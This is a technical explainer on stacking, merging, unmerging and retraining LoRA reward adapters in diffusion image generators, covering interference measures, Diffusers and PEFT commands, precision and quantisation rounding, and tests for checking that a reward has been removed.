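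ParetoSlider's large lead over the five separately trained models is harder to interpret. Each of the five trained for as many epochs as ParetoSlider, but in the generation task they tended to collapse towards the dominant reward. This suggests that the rewards were badly balanced in those runs, not that one adjustable model is inherently better than five specialised ones.

The baselines included neither weight mixing nor output mixing. Golan and colleagues object that both require a separate checkpoint for each reward. That is a serious drawback for full models but a minor one for adapters, so the comparison that matters most for choosing between these methods is missing.

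### Why a slider does not remove a reward

Setting the sketch weight to 0 sets ParetoSlider to produce the most photorealistic pictures it has learned to make. This doesn't remove the sketch training, because both rewards shaped the same adapter and small networks. To find out how much influence remains, a developer could compare the pictures with those from an adapter trained only on photorealism.

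The slider also has no position for the base model, because the reward weights always add up to 1. To get the base model back, the developer has to switch off the adapter and both small networks. Even this may not restore the original Stable Diffusion 3.5, because the main generation model started from a checkpoint already trained on PickScore and CLIPScore. If that training became part of the frozen weights, it would remain.

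A faulty reward is harder to fix with ParetoSlider than with separate adapters, because the whole adjustable model needs retraining. Golan and colleagues give the example of a sketch reward that responds to greyscale pictures, and warn that one bad reward can distort every trade-off. If the sketch reward had its own adapter, the developer could discard that adapter and train a new one.

### Cost, trade-off quality and removability

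| Method | Training runs | Network passes per step | Trade-off quality | Removing one reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on a weighted sum | One per trade-off | One | Strong in Cheng and colleagues' tests, weak in Golan and colleagues' | Train again without it |
| Weight mixing | One per reward | One | Good in Prabhudesai and colleagues' test, poor in Cheng and colleagues' | Leave its adapter out of the mixture |
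| Output mixing | One per reward | One per active adapter | Close to retraining on Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stop running its adapter |
| Random adapter at each step | One per reward | One | Close to output mixing | Stop drawing its adapter |
| ParetoSlider | One for all rewards | One | Best in its own tests, but not compared with mixing | Not possible without retraining; a weight of 0 only changes the output |

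## Stacking a reward adapter with other adapters

Users of image generators often want a reward adapter to run beside an adapter for something else, such as drawing a particular dog, imitating watercolour or finishing in four steps instead of 50. Both adapters then usually run at full strength:

W = W₀ + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂,

where each B includes its adapter's factor α/r. Neither gives up strength to the other, as adapters do in a mixture whose weights add up to 1, so the network moves further from anything that training produced.

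Switching off the reward adapter leaves W₀ + B₂A₂, exactly the weights the model has with only the other adapter. The reward adapter's effect while it is on is much harder to determine.

### Why the weights add but the effects do not

Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Unraveling LoRA Interference*, write out what happens in one layer. If h is an input of the kind that adapter 1 learned to handle, the stacked layer produces

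(W₀ + B₁A₁)h + B₂A₂h.

The first term is the output that adapter 1 had in training, and the second is a disturbance from adapter 2. This sum is exact, but the next layer receives an input that adapter 1 was not trained on.

Suppose a network has two layers, each of which multiplies its input by 1. A reward adapter adds 0.5 to the first multiplier and a style adapter adds 0.5 to the second. For an input of 1, the base network gives 1, either adapter alone gives 1.5, and both together give 2.25. If the two effects were additive, the result would be 2.

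A sampler feeds each result back into the network. After two steps, either adapter alone gives 2.25, so adding their gains would give 3.5, but the stack gives 5.06. Real networks also contain nonlinear functions, so two adapters can weaken each other as easily as strengthen each other.

### Measuring the overlap

A common measure of interference between two updates is

χ = ‖ΔW₁ᵀΔW₂‖,

where ΔW is an adapter's whole update BA, and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The product equals A₁ᵀ(B₁ᵀB₂)A₂, so χ is zero whenever the small r × r matrix B₁ᵀB₂ is zero.

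Zero overlap means the two adapters' changes to the layer's output are at right angles, whatever the inputs, so neither can cancel or reinforce the other at that layer. But B₂A₂h can still be large, and later layers can combine the two changes. The adapters in the example above have zero overlap because they change different layers, but they still interact.

A nonzero χ doesn't show whether two adapters help or hinder each other, because χ is the same for two identical updates as for two opposite ones. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also uses the cosine between updates, which is negative when they partly cancel and close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction and may overshoot. The paper lists another failure, in which one adapter shifts the network's internal features on the other's inputs even though the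 updates look nearly orthogonal.

The cosine can be misleading when it is computed over the whole network's update as one long vector. *Model Merging with SVD to Tie the Knots* (2024) gives an example with networks that compute w₂ · max(0, w₁x). One has weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) and responds to positive inputs. The other has weights (−1, 1) and responds to negative ones. The two weight vectors are at right angles, yet their sum is (0, 2), which gives zero for every input. Computing χ layer by layer would reveal the problem, because χ is 1 in both layers.

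*LILAC* (Lupaşcu, Ripa and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between independently trained adapters that each draw one particular person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap averaged 0.106, compared with 0.020 for random adapters of the same size. The trained adapters all had the same kind of job, so a reward adapter and a face adapter may overlap more or less than this.

*LORASPACE* (Sathiyalogeswaran, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that three collections of diffusion adapters needed only 46% to 57% as many directions as the sum of their ranks. Most of this reduction came from the limited width of the layers and from weak directions within each adapter, not from overlap between adapters, so it is weak evidence about whether the adapters conflict.

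### Interference in the weights and in the picture

If overlap between adapters were the main problem, removing it should help. An earlier method, Orthogonal Adaptation, removes overlap by giving each adapter its own fixed output directions. On SDXL, it kept people as recognisable after merging as before (a score of 0.74 both times), while simply averaging ordinary adapters lowered the score from 0.68 to 0.10.

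Lupaşcu and colleagues tried it on a newer model, Qwen-Image-Edit, with three people in each picture. They used a face-recognition network to check whether each person was recognisable.

| How the adapters were combined | Share of people recognised |
|---|---|
| One person, one adapter | 0.94 |
| Three people, one adapter active at a time | 0.50 |
| Three ordinary adapters added together | 0.43 |
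| Three orthogonal adapters added together | 0.36 |

The orthogonal adapters' output directions barely overlapped, yet ordinary adapters did better at every rank from 16 to 256. The suggested reason is that every adapter acts on the whole picture, so each face receives all three identities. (The table in the paper describes all the combinations as using identical adapters, but 0.43 is also its result for separately trained ordinary ones.)

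*MORE* (Xia, 2026) separates the two problems using 20 subject adapters for the image generator FLUX.1. The first is interference in the weights. With ten adapters loaded, the nine not needed for a prompt's subject typically changed the layer outputs with about eight times the energy of the subject's own adapter. The second comes from sharing positions in the image. With only the two requested adapters loaded, both subjects appeared in 1.7% of images, compared with 26.7% for the base model prompted only with words such as "cat" and "teapot".

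Merging all ten adapters, with the merge fitted to preserve each one's response to its own prompts, kept both subjects in only 22.5% of images when used alone. Steering each region's attention towards its own subject's words raised this to 74.2%, and the full method reached 94.2%. Applying the full steering to the two original adapters, without the merge, reached only 59.2%. Xia's adapters all used the same trigger word, which added to the interference.

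The steering would be hard to use with a reward adapter. Two subjects can occupy separate regions, but a reward for attractiveness applies to the whole picture, including the region that a subject adapter generates.

In Xia's results, loading the two subject adapters lowered the average ImageReward score from −0.30 to −2.03, although no reward adapter was involved. The base model's own images averaged 0.78 when both subjects were present and −0.71 when one was missing. A low score from a stack may therefore mean that a subject is missing, even if the reward adapter is still working.

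### Keeping adapters apart

Zhang and Zhou's OSRM separates the directions that adapters read from, whereas Orthogonal Adaptation separates the directions they write to. Before training an adapter, OSRM passes examples from the other tasks through the model and finds the r directions in which the examples' internal features vary least. These directions become the starting rows of A, and B starts at zero as usual. Freezing A reduced accuracy, so Zhang and Zhou let it train, and it changed by at most about 14%.

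OSRM was tested on adapters for eight language tasks. With RoBERTa-large, a language model, the adapters added together scored an average of 70.0 with ordinary training and 76.6 with OSRM. Used separately, the adapters averaged about 88.

OSRM suits adapters that handle different inputs, but a reward adapter and a watercolour adapter work on the same pictures. A reward adapter that did not respond to the features of watercolours would not change their style, but it would not improve them either.

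KnOTS, from *Model Merging with SVD to Tie the Knots*, merges adapters after training. It places their updates side by side and uses a singular value decomposition to write them as UΣV₁ᵀ and UΣV₂ᵀ, with the same output directions U and strengths Σ. It then merges V₁ and V₂ and multiplies the transposed result by UΣ. This makes no difference for plain addition, since UΣ(V₁ + V₂)ᵀ is the sum of the original updates. It can help merging rules that treat entries individually, such as TIES, which drops small entries and resolves sign conflicts. KnOTS improved merging by up to 4.3% on vision and language tasks. However, a rule like TIES discards parts of both updates, so subtracting the reward adapter afterwards would not recover the model with only the other adapter.

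Another approach uses at most one adapter in each layer. *Dynamic Training-Free Fusion of Subject and Style LoRAs* (2026) compares a subject adapter and a style adapter at each layer and selects the one that changes the features more. *K-LoRA* (2025) reports that using adapters in only some layers at each step works about as well as using them in every layer. It also finds that subject adapters work best early in denoising and style adapters late. Adapters in different layers can still interact, as in the two-layer example. A reward adapter that makes small changes in many layers might also rarely be selected.

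LILAC keeps only one adapter active in the whole network at a time. It adds each person in a separate run, without changing the picture made so far. This prevents the adapters' weights from interfering with each other, but a picture of three people takes 132 seconds. A reward adapter with its own run would have to edit an existing picture, which ordinary reward training doesn't teach.

*LoRAtorio* (Foteinopoulou, Budvytis and Liwicki, 2025) uses output mixing with weights that vary across the image. At each denoising step, it runs every adapter separately and compares small patches of each prediction with the same patches of the base model's. The adapter that differs most from the base gets the most weight in that patch. This works because a subject adapter behaves more like the base model when the prompt is about something else. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the CLIP score of merged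 adapters fell from 33.7 with two adapters to 32.4 with five, while LoRAtorio's rose from 35.2 to 36.6. A reward adapter may change almost every patch of every picture, so the same rule could give it too much weight everywhere.

Complete separation would also defeat the purpose of a reward adapter, which is supposed to change how the dog looks. Sathiyalogeswaran and colleagues note that adding the adapters' updates preserves useful interactions, such as a lighting adapter changing a character's appearance.

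Combining adapters is not guaranteed to combine their abilities either. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained one language-model adapter on who is married to whom and another on where people live. With the two combined, the model correctly answered less than 10% of questions about where someone's spouse lives. Similarly, combining an adapter for attractive pictures with one for watercolours may not produce attractive watercolours.

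### Whether low-rank adapters merge badly

*Model Merging with SVD to Tie the Knots* reports that merging works well for fully fine-tuned models but much less well for low-rank adapters. It proposes that each adapter can use only a few directions, so adapters for different tasks process the same input in unrelated ways. *Rethinking Layer-wise Model Merging through Chain of Merges* (2025) also finds adapters harder to merge. The cause is less well established, since this second paper gives nearly the opposite explanation, that adapters crowd into the same dominant directions and compete.

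Newer results suggest that how well adapters merge depends heavily on how they were trained. In *Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026), simply adding ordinary adapters for 20 image-classification tasks kept about 70% of the separate adapters' accuracy. Simple merging kept over 93% when the classifier's text prompts were learned before the adapters were trained. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) argues that training the separate models for too long makes them merge worse.

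*Will it Merge?* (2026) finds that answers to factual questions survive merging better when the base model already had better knowledge of the facts. This held for adapters of rank 8 and rank 256 and for full fine-tuning, so the effect is not specific to low rank.

In *A Broader Look at Model Merging*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) merged fully fine-tuned language models and then trained them further. Low-rank training usually beat full-weight training at this stage, they think because the adapters overfitted less to a small dataset. This doesn't reverse the KnOTS finding, because the adapters were trained after the merge. None of these results shows low-rank adapters merging better than fully fine-tuned models under the same conditions.

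These experiments used classifiers and language models. If prior knowledge plays the same role in image generators, a reward adapter might stack better than a subject adapter. Reward training with a KL penalty mostly makes some of the base model's existing outputs more likely, whereas subject training has to add a new face.

### Adapters for faster sampling

An adapter for faster sampling changes the denoising chain on which the reward adapter was trained. The survey *Efficient Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that one such adapter, LCM-LoRA, can be added to a task adapter while maintaining image quality. *CollectionLoRA* (2026), however, reports that combining a speed adapter with visual-effect adapters causes effects to bleed into each other, changes meaning and weakens styles. The two papers discuss different adapters, so a good result with one pair does not guarantee a good result with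 another.

CollectionLoRA trains up to 50 effects and fast sampling into a single adapter. Several methods similarly train a reward and fast sampling into one adapter. *Diffusion Fine-tuning with Rewarded Moment Matching Distillation* points out a weakness these methods share: their images drift away from those of the slower model being imitated, which gradually degrades the training signal for speed. Users also can't switch off the reward without losing the speed.

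Training the reward adapter on a model that is already fast, as Ba and colleagues did, makes the adapter safer to remove, because switching it off restores the fast model.

### A test with four conditions

No one seems to have published measurements of a reward adapter running beside a subject, style or speed adapter. LILAC, MORE and LoRAtorio tested adapters for subjects, characters and styles, and KnOTS and OSRM tested adapters for classification and language tasks. The closest direct evidence comes from Clark and colleagues, who combined two reward adapters and switched one on or off during sampling.

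Anyone with the two adapter files can run the missing test. It compares images generated under four conditions, using the same prompts, starting noise and sampler. The reward scores below are invented for illustration.

| | Style adapter off | Style adapter on |
|---|---|---|
| Reward adapter off | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Reward adapter on | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Gain from the reward adapter | 0.60 | 0.35 |

The reward adapter raises the score by 0.60 alone and by 0.35 beside the style adapter, so the interaction is 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25. Adding the style adapter to the reward adapter lowers the score by 0.35, from 0.80 to 0.45, but 0.10 of that drop is the style adapter's own effect, which occurs even without a reward adapter.

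The percentage of the gain retained also depends on the baseline. Tang and colleagues define retention as the stack's gain over the base model divided by the reward adapter's gain when used alone, which gives 0.25/0.60, or 42%. Measured against the style adapter alone, the reward adapter keeps 0.35/0.60, or 58%, of its gain. The second figure better describes what a user would lose by switching off the reward adapter.

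The sign of the interaction depends on whether it is measured in differences or ratios. The reward adapter multiplies the score by 4 alone and by 4.5 beside the style adapter, so the interaction is positive when measured in ratios. Ratios aren't meaningful for a score that can be negative, such as ImageReward. A developer should choose between differences and ratios before seeing the results, and check that a negative interaction isn't just caused by the score approaching its maximum.

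The developer should also score the same images for style, because the reward adapter may damage the style more than the style adapter damages the reward. When using a subject adapter, the developer should separately check that the subject is present.

Each adapter also needs to work on its own. In *Audit Before You Merge* (2026), merging four working language-model adapters lowered accuracy on a mathematics test by 10.5 percentage points. When the set included a defective adapter, accuracy fell by 21.7 points, and a developer could easily have blamed that loss on interference between the adapters.

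Adding a third adapter raises the number of conditions to eight, since each adapter can be on or off. Testing only the pairs takes fewer runs, but three adapters can conflict even when every pair works well. If the third adapter is for speed, the four conditions without it may give poor images when sampled in four steps. It is then simpler to treat the model with the speed adapter as the base and test the four combinations of the other two adapters on it.

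## Merging an adapter into the weights, taking it out and checking the result

Developers can remove one adapter from a stack of separate adapters by switching it off. They can't do this after merging, which adds the adapter's update to the base weights and stores only the sum. Recovering the base model then depends on what the developer kept and how precisely the sum was stored.

### Why developers merge

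A separate adapter adds two thin matrix multiplications to every adapted layer at every denoising step. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a rank-8 adapter needs only 1.6% more arithmetic, but starting many small operations can take longer than the arithmetic itself. Merging the adapter into the weights removes both the extra arithmetic and the time spent starting these operations.

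A merged model also fits in one file and has the same structure as the base model, so it runs in software that doesn't support adapters. Hugging Face, a company that maintains much of the open software for these models, gives another reason in its LoRA guide for Diffusers, a library for running image generators. Users who want to compile the network into faster code first have to merge the adapter and unload it. (Those who switch adapters often can instead load each new adapter in place of the old one, usually without compiling again.)

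After merging, however, the user can no longer adjust the adapter scale. Reducing the reward's influence later, or running the base model for the early steps and the adapted model for the rest, would require a second copy of the network.

### Switching off, unloading and merging

The commands below come from Diffusers and from PEFT, Hugging Face's library for training adapters. Hugging Face's *Tuners* describes the PEFT commands.

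| Command | Base weights in memory | Adapter in memory | How to get the base model back |
|---|---|---|---|
| `disable_lora` (Diffusers) | Unchanged | Yes | Already back |
| `unload_lora_weights` (Diffusers) | Unchanged | No | Already back |
| `fuse_lora` (Diffusers) | Changed | Yes | `unfuse_lora`, if only one adapter went in |
| `fuse_lora`, then `unload_lora_weights` | Changed | No | Reload the base model |
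| `merge_adapter` (PEFT) | Changed | Yes | `unmerge_adapter` |
| `merge_and_unload` (PEFT) | Changed | No | Reload the base model |

The mistake in the fourth row is easy to make because unloading normally restores the base model. After a merge, unloading only discards A and B, and the reward adapter's update stays in the weights.

Hugging Face advises users who have merged several adapters to reload the whole model. This is a limit of the software, since someone who knows every update could subtract them all by hand. Hugging Face's Diffusers reference labels merging and unmerging as experimental. Both libraries offer a "safe" merge, but it checks only for invalid numbers, not for rounding errors.

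### What subtraction needs

To undo a merge by subtraction, a developer needs the same adapter, the same scale and the same list of layers.

The scale at which an adapter is merged may be the product of two settings. In one of Hugging Face's examples, the user sets the adapter's weight to 0.7 and then merges it with a scale of 1.0, so 70% of the update goes into the model's weights. A developer who recorded only the 1.0 would subtract the full update when removing the adapter and leave the model at an adapter scale of −0.3.

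PEFT normally sets the training factor to α/r, but its rank-stabilised LoRA option uses α/√r. If r and α are both 16, the factor is 1 under the first rule and 4 under the second. Merging with the second rule and subtracting with the first would leave three quarters of the update in place.

Adapters can sit in the denoising network, the text encoder or both, and Diffusers lets users merge them into only some of these parts. Developers can also train biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, alongside an adapter. As Hugging Face warns in its LoRA guide for PEFT, switching off the adapter doesn't undo changes to the biases, and neither does subtracting BA.

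Some variants of LoRA change the base weights before training begins. PiSSA, for example, moves the strongest directions of W₀ into the adapter and freezes the remainder:

W₀ = W_res + B₀A₀.

Training turns B₀A₀ into BA, so the merged matrix is W_res + BA. Subtracting BA leaves W_res, which is the base matrix without its strongest directions and would probably produce a broken model. Subtracting BA − B₀A₀ instead restores the base matrix, but the developer needs the adapter's starting values to do this. OLoRA and LoRA-GA also alter the base weights before training.

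### When rounding loses the update

Even the right subtraction can fail to restore the original weights exactly, because computers store weights with limited precision. Many developers use bfloat16, a 16-bit format. Between 1 and 2, its numbers are 0.0078125 apart, and between 0.5 and 1 they are half as far apart.

Suppose a weight is 1.0 and the adapter adds 0.003. The sum, 1.003, is closer to 1.0 than to the next number the computer can store, 1.0078125, so it is rounded to 1.0 and the update is lost. Subtracting 0.003 to remove the adapter then gives 0.997, which is rounded to 0.99609375. This leaves the base weight off by about 0.0039, which is more than the update itself.

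| Format | Gap just above 1 | Weight after merging | Weight after subtracting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit float | 0.00000012 | 1.0030000 | 1.0 |
| 16-bit float | 0.00098 | 1.00293 | 1.0 |
| bfloat16 | 0.0078 | 1.0 | 0.99609375 |

The weight in this example is a special case because the gaps between representable numbers are smaller just below 1.0 than just above it. A weight of 1.5 also loses the update in the merge, but subtracting the update gives 1.497, which rounds back to 1.5. Where the gaps on both sides of a weight are equal, subtraction returns the original weight except in exact ties.

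Rounding error is worst for small weights with large updates, because floating-point numbers are spaced farther apart as they get larger. In an extreme case, merging an update of 1 into a weight of 0.01 gives 1.0078125 after rounding. Subtracting the update then leaves 0.0078125, which is 22% below the original weight.

Rounding can therefore make the merge inaccurate even where the base weights are preserved. In bfloat16, an update smaller than about 0.2% of its weight is always lost, and one larger than about 0.4% always changes the weight. A reward adapter made of many small updates could lose much of its effect when merged. Keeping the adapter separate avoids this problem because the layer computes the adapter's contribution from A and B and adds it to the layer's output, not to each weight.

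In the Hugging Face forum thread *Model merging leads to different output*, a developer merged a 32-bit adapter into a bfloat16 language model. About 10% of the final activations were identical to those before the merge, but some differed significantly. The developer suspected that small errors were compounding through the model's 32 layers, and someone replied that some loss of precision was inevitable. Such errors may compound further in a diffusion model, since each denoising step starts from the result of the last.

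Merging in 32-bit precision and storing the result in 32 bits avoids most of these errors. Converting a bfloat16 merge to 32 bits afterwards does not restore the lost digits.

### Quantised weights

Quantisation saves more memory by storing each weight in very few bits. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and a block of neighbouring weights shares a scale that sets those values. Hugging Face's *Quantization* describes QLoRA, a method that freezes a model in this form and trains an adapter on top. QLoRA can fine-tune a language model with 65 billion parameters on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card.

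Merging into such a model means converting the block to ordinary numbers, adding the update and quantising the block again. Merging an adapter and then subtracting it can change weights that the adapter didn't update. Suppose the available values run from −7 to 7 steps, and the block's largest weight sets the step size. If the block contains weights of 0.7 and 0.2, the step is 0.1. The adapter adds 0.21 to the large weight and nothing to the small one. The large weight is now 0.91, so the step grows to 0.13 and the small weight moves to the nearest available value, 0.26. Subtracting the update brings the large weight back to 0.7 and the step back to 0.1, but the small weight rounds to 0.3 instead of returning to 0.2.

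A post in another forum thread, *CPU offloading error scenario* (2026), describes a small test of merging an adapter into a Gemma 4 language model, using three prompts. When the tester merged the adapter into 4-bit weights, the model's output never matched its output with the adapter kept separate, and it matched the base model's output on one of the three prompts. When the tester merged the adapter into a fresh bfloat16 copy instead, the output matched that of the model with the separate adapter on all three prompts.

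The test is good evidence that a 4-bit merge can go wrong, but weak evidence that a bfloat16 merge is exact, because a language model can pick the same words despite small numerical errors. Similar errors in an image model may change the pixels.

The thread *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora* quotes training documentation that recommends converting the 4-bit base to higher precision before merging. This keeps the rounded values that the adapter trained with, while reloading the original release restores the unrounded ones. These are different models, so the developer should record which one counts as the base. In the Gemma test, converting the loaded model in place made the merge fail with an error, but reloading worked.

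### Why a saved copy is safer

Loading a saved copy of the base model restores every weight exactly, without requiring the adapter, its scale or a list of the layers it was applied to. The merging function in torchtune, a fine-tuning library from PyTorch, overwrites the weights it receives, and its documentation advises users to copy them first if they want to keep the originals.

A fingerprint of the base file, such as a cryptographic hash, takes almost no space and can confirm that a restored file is identical, but it can't repair one that differs.

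*Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that merging an adapter does not guarantee that the base weights stay hidden, even if the base copy is deleted.

### Why a merged sum has no unique split

A developer who saved a copy of the base weights can subtract it from the merged weights to find the total change. If the merge included two reward adapters, this total is ΔW₁ + ΔW₂, which, like a saved mixture, can't be split uniquely into the two adapters' changes.

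A natural idea is to separate the two with a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions and gives the strength of each. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, and write each matrix with a semicolon between its rows. An aesthetic adapter and a prompt-fidelity adapter contribute

[3 0; 0 0] + [2 2; 2 2] = [5 2; 2 2].

The aesthetic update acts along the direction (1, 0) and the fidelity update along (1, 1). Decomposing their sum gives the directions (2, 1), with strength 6, and (−1, 2), with strength 1. Neither matches the direction of either update. Subtracting the stronger component on the assumption that it was the fidelity update would leave [0.2 −0.4; −0.4 0.8], which looks nothing like the aesthetic update.

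The method fails here because singular directions are always perpendicular, and two training runs have no reason to choose perpendicular directions. Even if they did, the answer could be ambiguous. When both updates have the same strength,

[1 0; 0 0] + [0 0; 0 1] = [½ ½; ½ ½] + [½ −½; −½ ½],

and both sides are valid decompositions of the same matrix.

Combining adapters in PEFT can lose information even if they aren't merged into the base. The default method decomposes their sum into singular directions and keeps only as many as the highest rank among the original adapters. The sum of two rank-8 adapters can have rank 16, so this may discard half of the directions. The "cat" option avoids the loss by storing the original matrices side by side.

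PEFT also has a function that weakens "intruder dimensions", singular directions that appear during training and differ greatly from those of the base weights. This is meant to recover abilities that the model lost in training, but Hugging Face warns that it always removes some of what the adapter learned. The function can't target a single reward, because it selects directions by comparing them with the base weights.

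The reliable way to drop the aesthetic reward is to start from the saved base and add only the fidelity adapter. The fidelity adapter's score may still change, because adapters that run together can affect each other.

### How to check that the reward is gone

The reference model for checking a full removal is the base model. If the developer wants to keep another reward, the reference is the base model with only that reward's adapter, because training on one reward can also raise the score on another.

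It also helps to run every comparison on the model as it was before the removal, because a test that can't distinguish that model from the reference can't show whether the removal worked.

1. **Compare the weights.** Subtract the reference from the restored model in every part, including the text encoder and the biases, and record the largest difference in each layer. An average over the whole network could hide one layer that the developer forgot. This test misses anything outside the weight files, such as an adapter that the software loads at startup or a changed guidance setting.

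2. **Compare outputs from identical seeds.** Use the same prompts, sampler, guidance, numerical precision and hardware. It is safest to save the starting noise itself, since the same seed can produce different noise on another device. Matching images show only that the models agree on those prompts, so the set should include prompts on which the adapter had an obvious effect. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because a tiny rounding error early in sampling can lead to a different picture with no trace of the reward.

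3. **Measure the removed reward and the retained ones.** Use prompts that played no part in training or in choosing the adapter's settings. The removed reward should return to the reference score, and the retained rewards should stay at theirs. Equal averages can conceal large changes, for instance if some prompts score higher and others lower, so the developer should also look at the scores for each prompt. A second reward model can reveal changes that the first one doesn't measure.

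4. **Compare diversity.** Generate many images for each prompt and measure how much they vary. This can reveal leftover sameness even when the average reward has returned to normal. It can miss a bias that leaves the amount of variety unchanged, such as a shift from photographs to equally varied cartoons, or a difference that the image features don't capture.

5. **Set the pass thresholds from the reference model's own variation.** For a restored copy, the weight difference should be exactly zero. For images from identical seeds, run the reference twice, because some hardware gives slightly different results each time. For rewards and diversity, compare many pairs of batches from the reference with different seeds, and use the range that contains 95% of the differences.

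A threshold set this way depends heavily on the number of images. Suppose the reference model's reward scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 across seeds, and the adapter had raised the average by 0.4. These figures are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to real ones.

| Images per batch | 95% range for the difference between two reference batches | Share of the adapter's gain |
|---|---|---|
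| 100 | ±0.22 | 55% |
| 1,000 | ±0.07 | 18% |
| 10,000 | ±0.02 | 6% |

With 100 images, a model that kept half of the reward could easily pass the check. The developer should first decide how much leftover reward is acceptable, then generate enough images to detect that amount. Starting both models from the same noise can reduce the number needed, because much of the variation between images then cancels out.

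The forum testers compared language models' outputs before and after merging adapters, but did not subtract the adapters again. Clark and colleagues and Jena and colleagues could still scale their reward adapters separately, so their results don't show how much of a reward adapter's effect remains after it is subtracted from an image generator's merged weights.

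## Training further after a reward adapter has been added

Subtracting a merged adapter leaves small rounding errors. Further training causes a larger problem, because it fits new changes to a model that already contains the adapter.

### A one-weight example

In a simple example, a model has one weight, and its average output equals that weight. The weight starts at 0, and an aesthetic adapter adds 0.9. The developer then trains for prompt fidelity, which is best when the weight is 1.5, so this training adds 0.6. Where the 0.6 is stored determines what the developer can remove.

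If the developer keeps training the same adapter, the adapter file will contain a single update of 1.5. Switching the adapter off restores the base model and loses both objectives. Loading a copy saved before the fidelity training restores the aesthetic model, with its update of 0.9, but subtracting that copy from the final adapter leaves only an update of 0.6.

If the developer freezes the aesthetic adapter and trains a fidelity adapter beside it, the aesthetic file holds 0.9 and the fidelity file holds 0.6. Switching off the fidelity adapter restores the aesthetic model exactly, but switching off the aesthetic adapter leaves only 0.6 of the 1.5 that fidelity needs. To remove adapters trained this way cleanly, the developer has to start with the most recent one and work backward.

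Removing the aesthetic adapter after later training can also leave the model worse than the base model. If fidelity were best at 0, the later training would add −0.9 to cancel the adapter, and removing the adapter would then leave the model at −0.9.

If the developer merges the aesthetic adapter and trains all the weights, the model stores only the total, 1.5. Subtracting 0.9 leaves 0.6 again. Undoing the fidelity training now requires a copy of the merged model saved before that training, since there is no second adapter to switch off.

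Training a new model on the adapted model's outputs causes the opposite failure, in which the reward stays but the adapter file no longer describes it. Suppose the new model's outputs average three times its own weight. Training it on outputs that average 0.9 sets its weight to 0.3, and the aesthetic objective is fully present. Subtracting the adapter file's 0.9 then gives a weight of −0.6 and outputs that average −1.8. Even a new model with the same architecture could produce the same pictures with different weights, so there is no reason to expect its weights to contain the original BA.

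### Removing an earlier adapter from an image generator

No published experiment seems to have removed a reward adapter after later training. The closest test uses adapters that suppress a concept. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained such adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two methods, ESD and SDD. They then trained a second adapter on harmless anime-style pictures, either with the suppression adapter switched on or on the base model alone, in which case they attached the suppression adapter afterwards. The table gives averages over three anime datasets.

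| What the first adapter suppresses | Base model | First adapter only | Second adapter trained on top | Second adapter trained from the base, then combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style (ESD), similarity score | 0.313 | 0.171 | 0.199 | 0.165 |
| Nudity (ESD), share of images | 56.5% | 4.5% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Nudity (SDD), share of images | 56.5% | 3.7% | 29.1% | 1.8% |

With the suppression adapter in place, training on anime pictures undid about a fifth of the drop in Van Gogh similarity. Training the unsuppressed base model on the same pictures left its similarity almost unchanged, at 0.314, so the pictures themselves don't explain the increase.

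Kim and colleagues suggest that the second adapter had learned part of the inverse of the first. When they subtracted the second adapter from the base model, nudity became less common, even for prompts that asked for it. Removing the first adapter but keeping the second exposed this partial inverse. In an experiment with five training pictures of sneakers, 62% of the resulting images were harmful, compared with 32% when the second adapter had been trained from the base model.

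*AnimateDiff*, a system that turns image generators into video generators, shows that this kind of removal can also work. According to *PIA* (2023), developers train a "domain adapter" on single frames from a video dataset so that it learns the dataset's low visual quality, then train a motion module with the adapter in place. *AnimateDiff* (2023) reports that lowering the adapter's scale from 1 to 0 afterwards improves the pictures and fades the dataset's watermark, and the module still produces motion.

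The difference probably depends on whether the earlier adapter makes the later training data easier or harder to fit. The domain adapter already accounted for the look of the videos, so the motion module had little left to learn about it. The suppression adapter made the model fit ordinary training pictures worse, so the second adapter learned to counteract it. A reward adapter could have either effect. If it makes every picture glossy and the later data are plain photographs, the new adapter may learn to remove gloss. Removing only the reward adapter would then give pictures plainer than the base model's.

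The length of training also matters. The model page *krea2 turbo training adapter* offers a helper adapter for training an image generator that samples in few steps, because training such a model directly soon destroys this ability. The adapter slows the damage during training, and the user removes it afterwards. The page recommends it for short runs and warns that long ones are likely to produce artefacts on removal. This is a developer's advice, given without measurements. Short runs are not always safe, though. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the suppressed content returned before the model had fully learned the anime style.

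### What later training does to the earlier objective

Further training can also weaken the earlier objective unintentionally. In *Low-Rank Continual Personalization of Diffusion Models*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and Deja (2024) taught an image generator ten objects in sequence, and repeated the test with ten styles. The table shows the results for objects. The score measures similarity to reference pictures, and forgetting is the average drop in score on earlier objects.

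| How the adapters were trained | Final score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.304 | – |
| One adapter, trained continuously | 0.402 | 0.144 |
| New adapter for each object, merged after training | 0.457 | 0.056 |
| The same, with each new A started orthogonal to earlier ones | 0.403 | 0.162 |
| Only the largest weight changes kept | 0.408 | 0.036 |

With one continuously trained adapter, performance on the first object fell back to about the base model's level. A developer who trains one adapter on a second reward may therefore lose much of what it learned from the first, but can't count on losing all of it. Starting the new adapters in orthogonal directions led to the most forgetting. The orthogonality constraint applied only to the starting values of A, which training could then change.

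The order of training can matter more than the method. In *T2I-ConBench*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained the image generator PixArt-α on four items (two dogs, a cat and a sneaker) and on two broad domains, nature and human poses. The scores below measure how well the model could still draw the items after all the training. The base model scored 0.008.

| Method | Items first, domains last | Domains first, items last |
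|---|---|---|
| One adapter, trained continuously | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| New adapter for each task, all added together | 0.000 | 0.230 |
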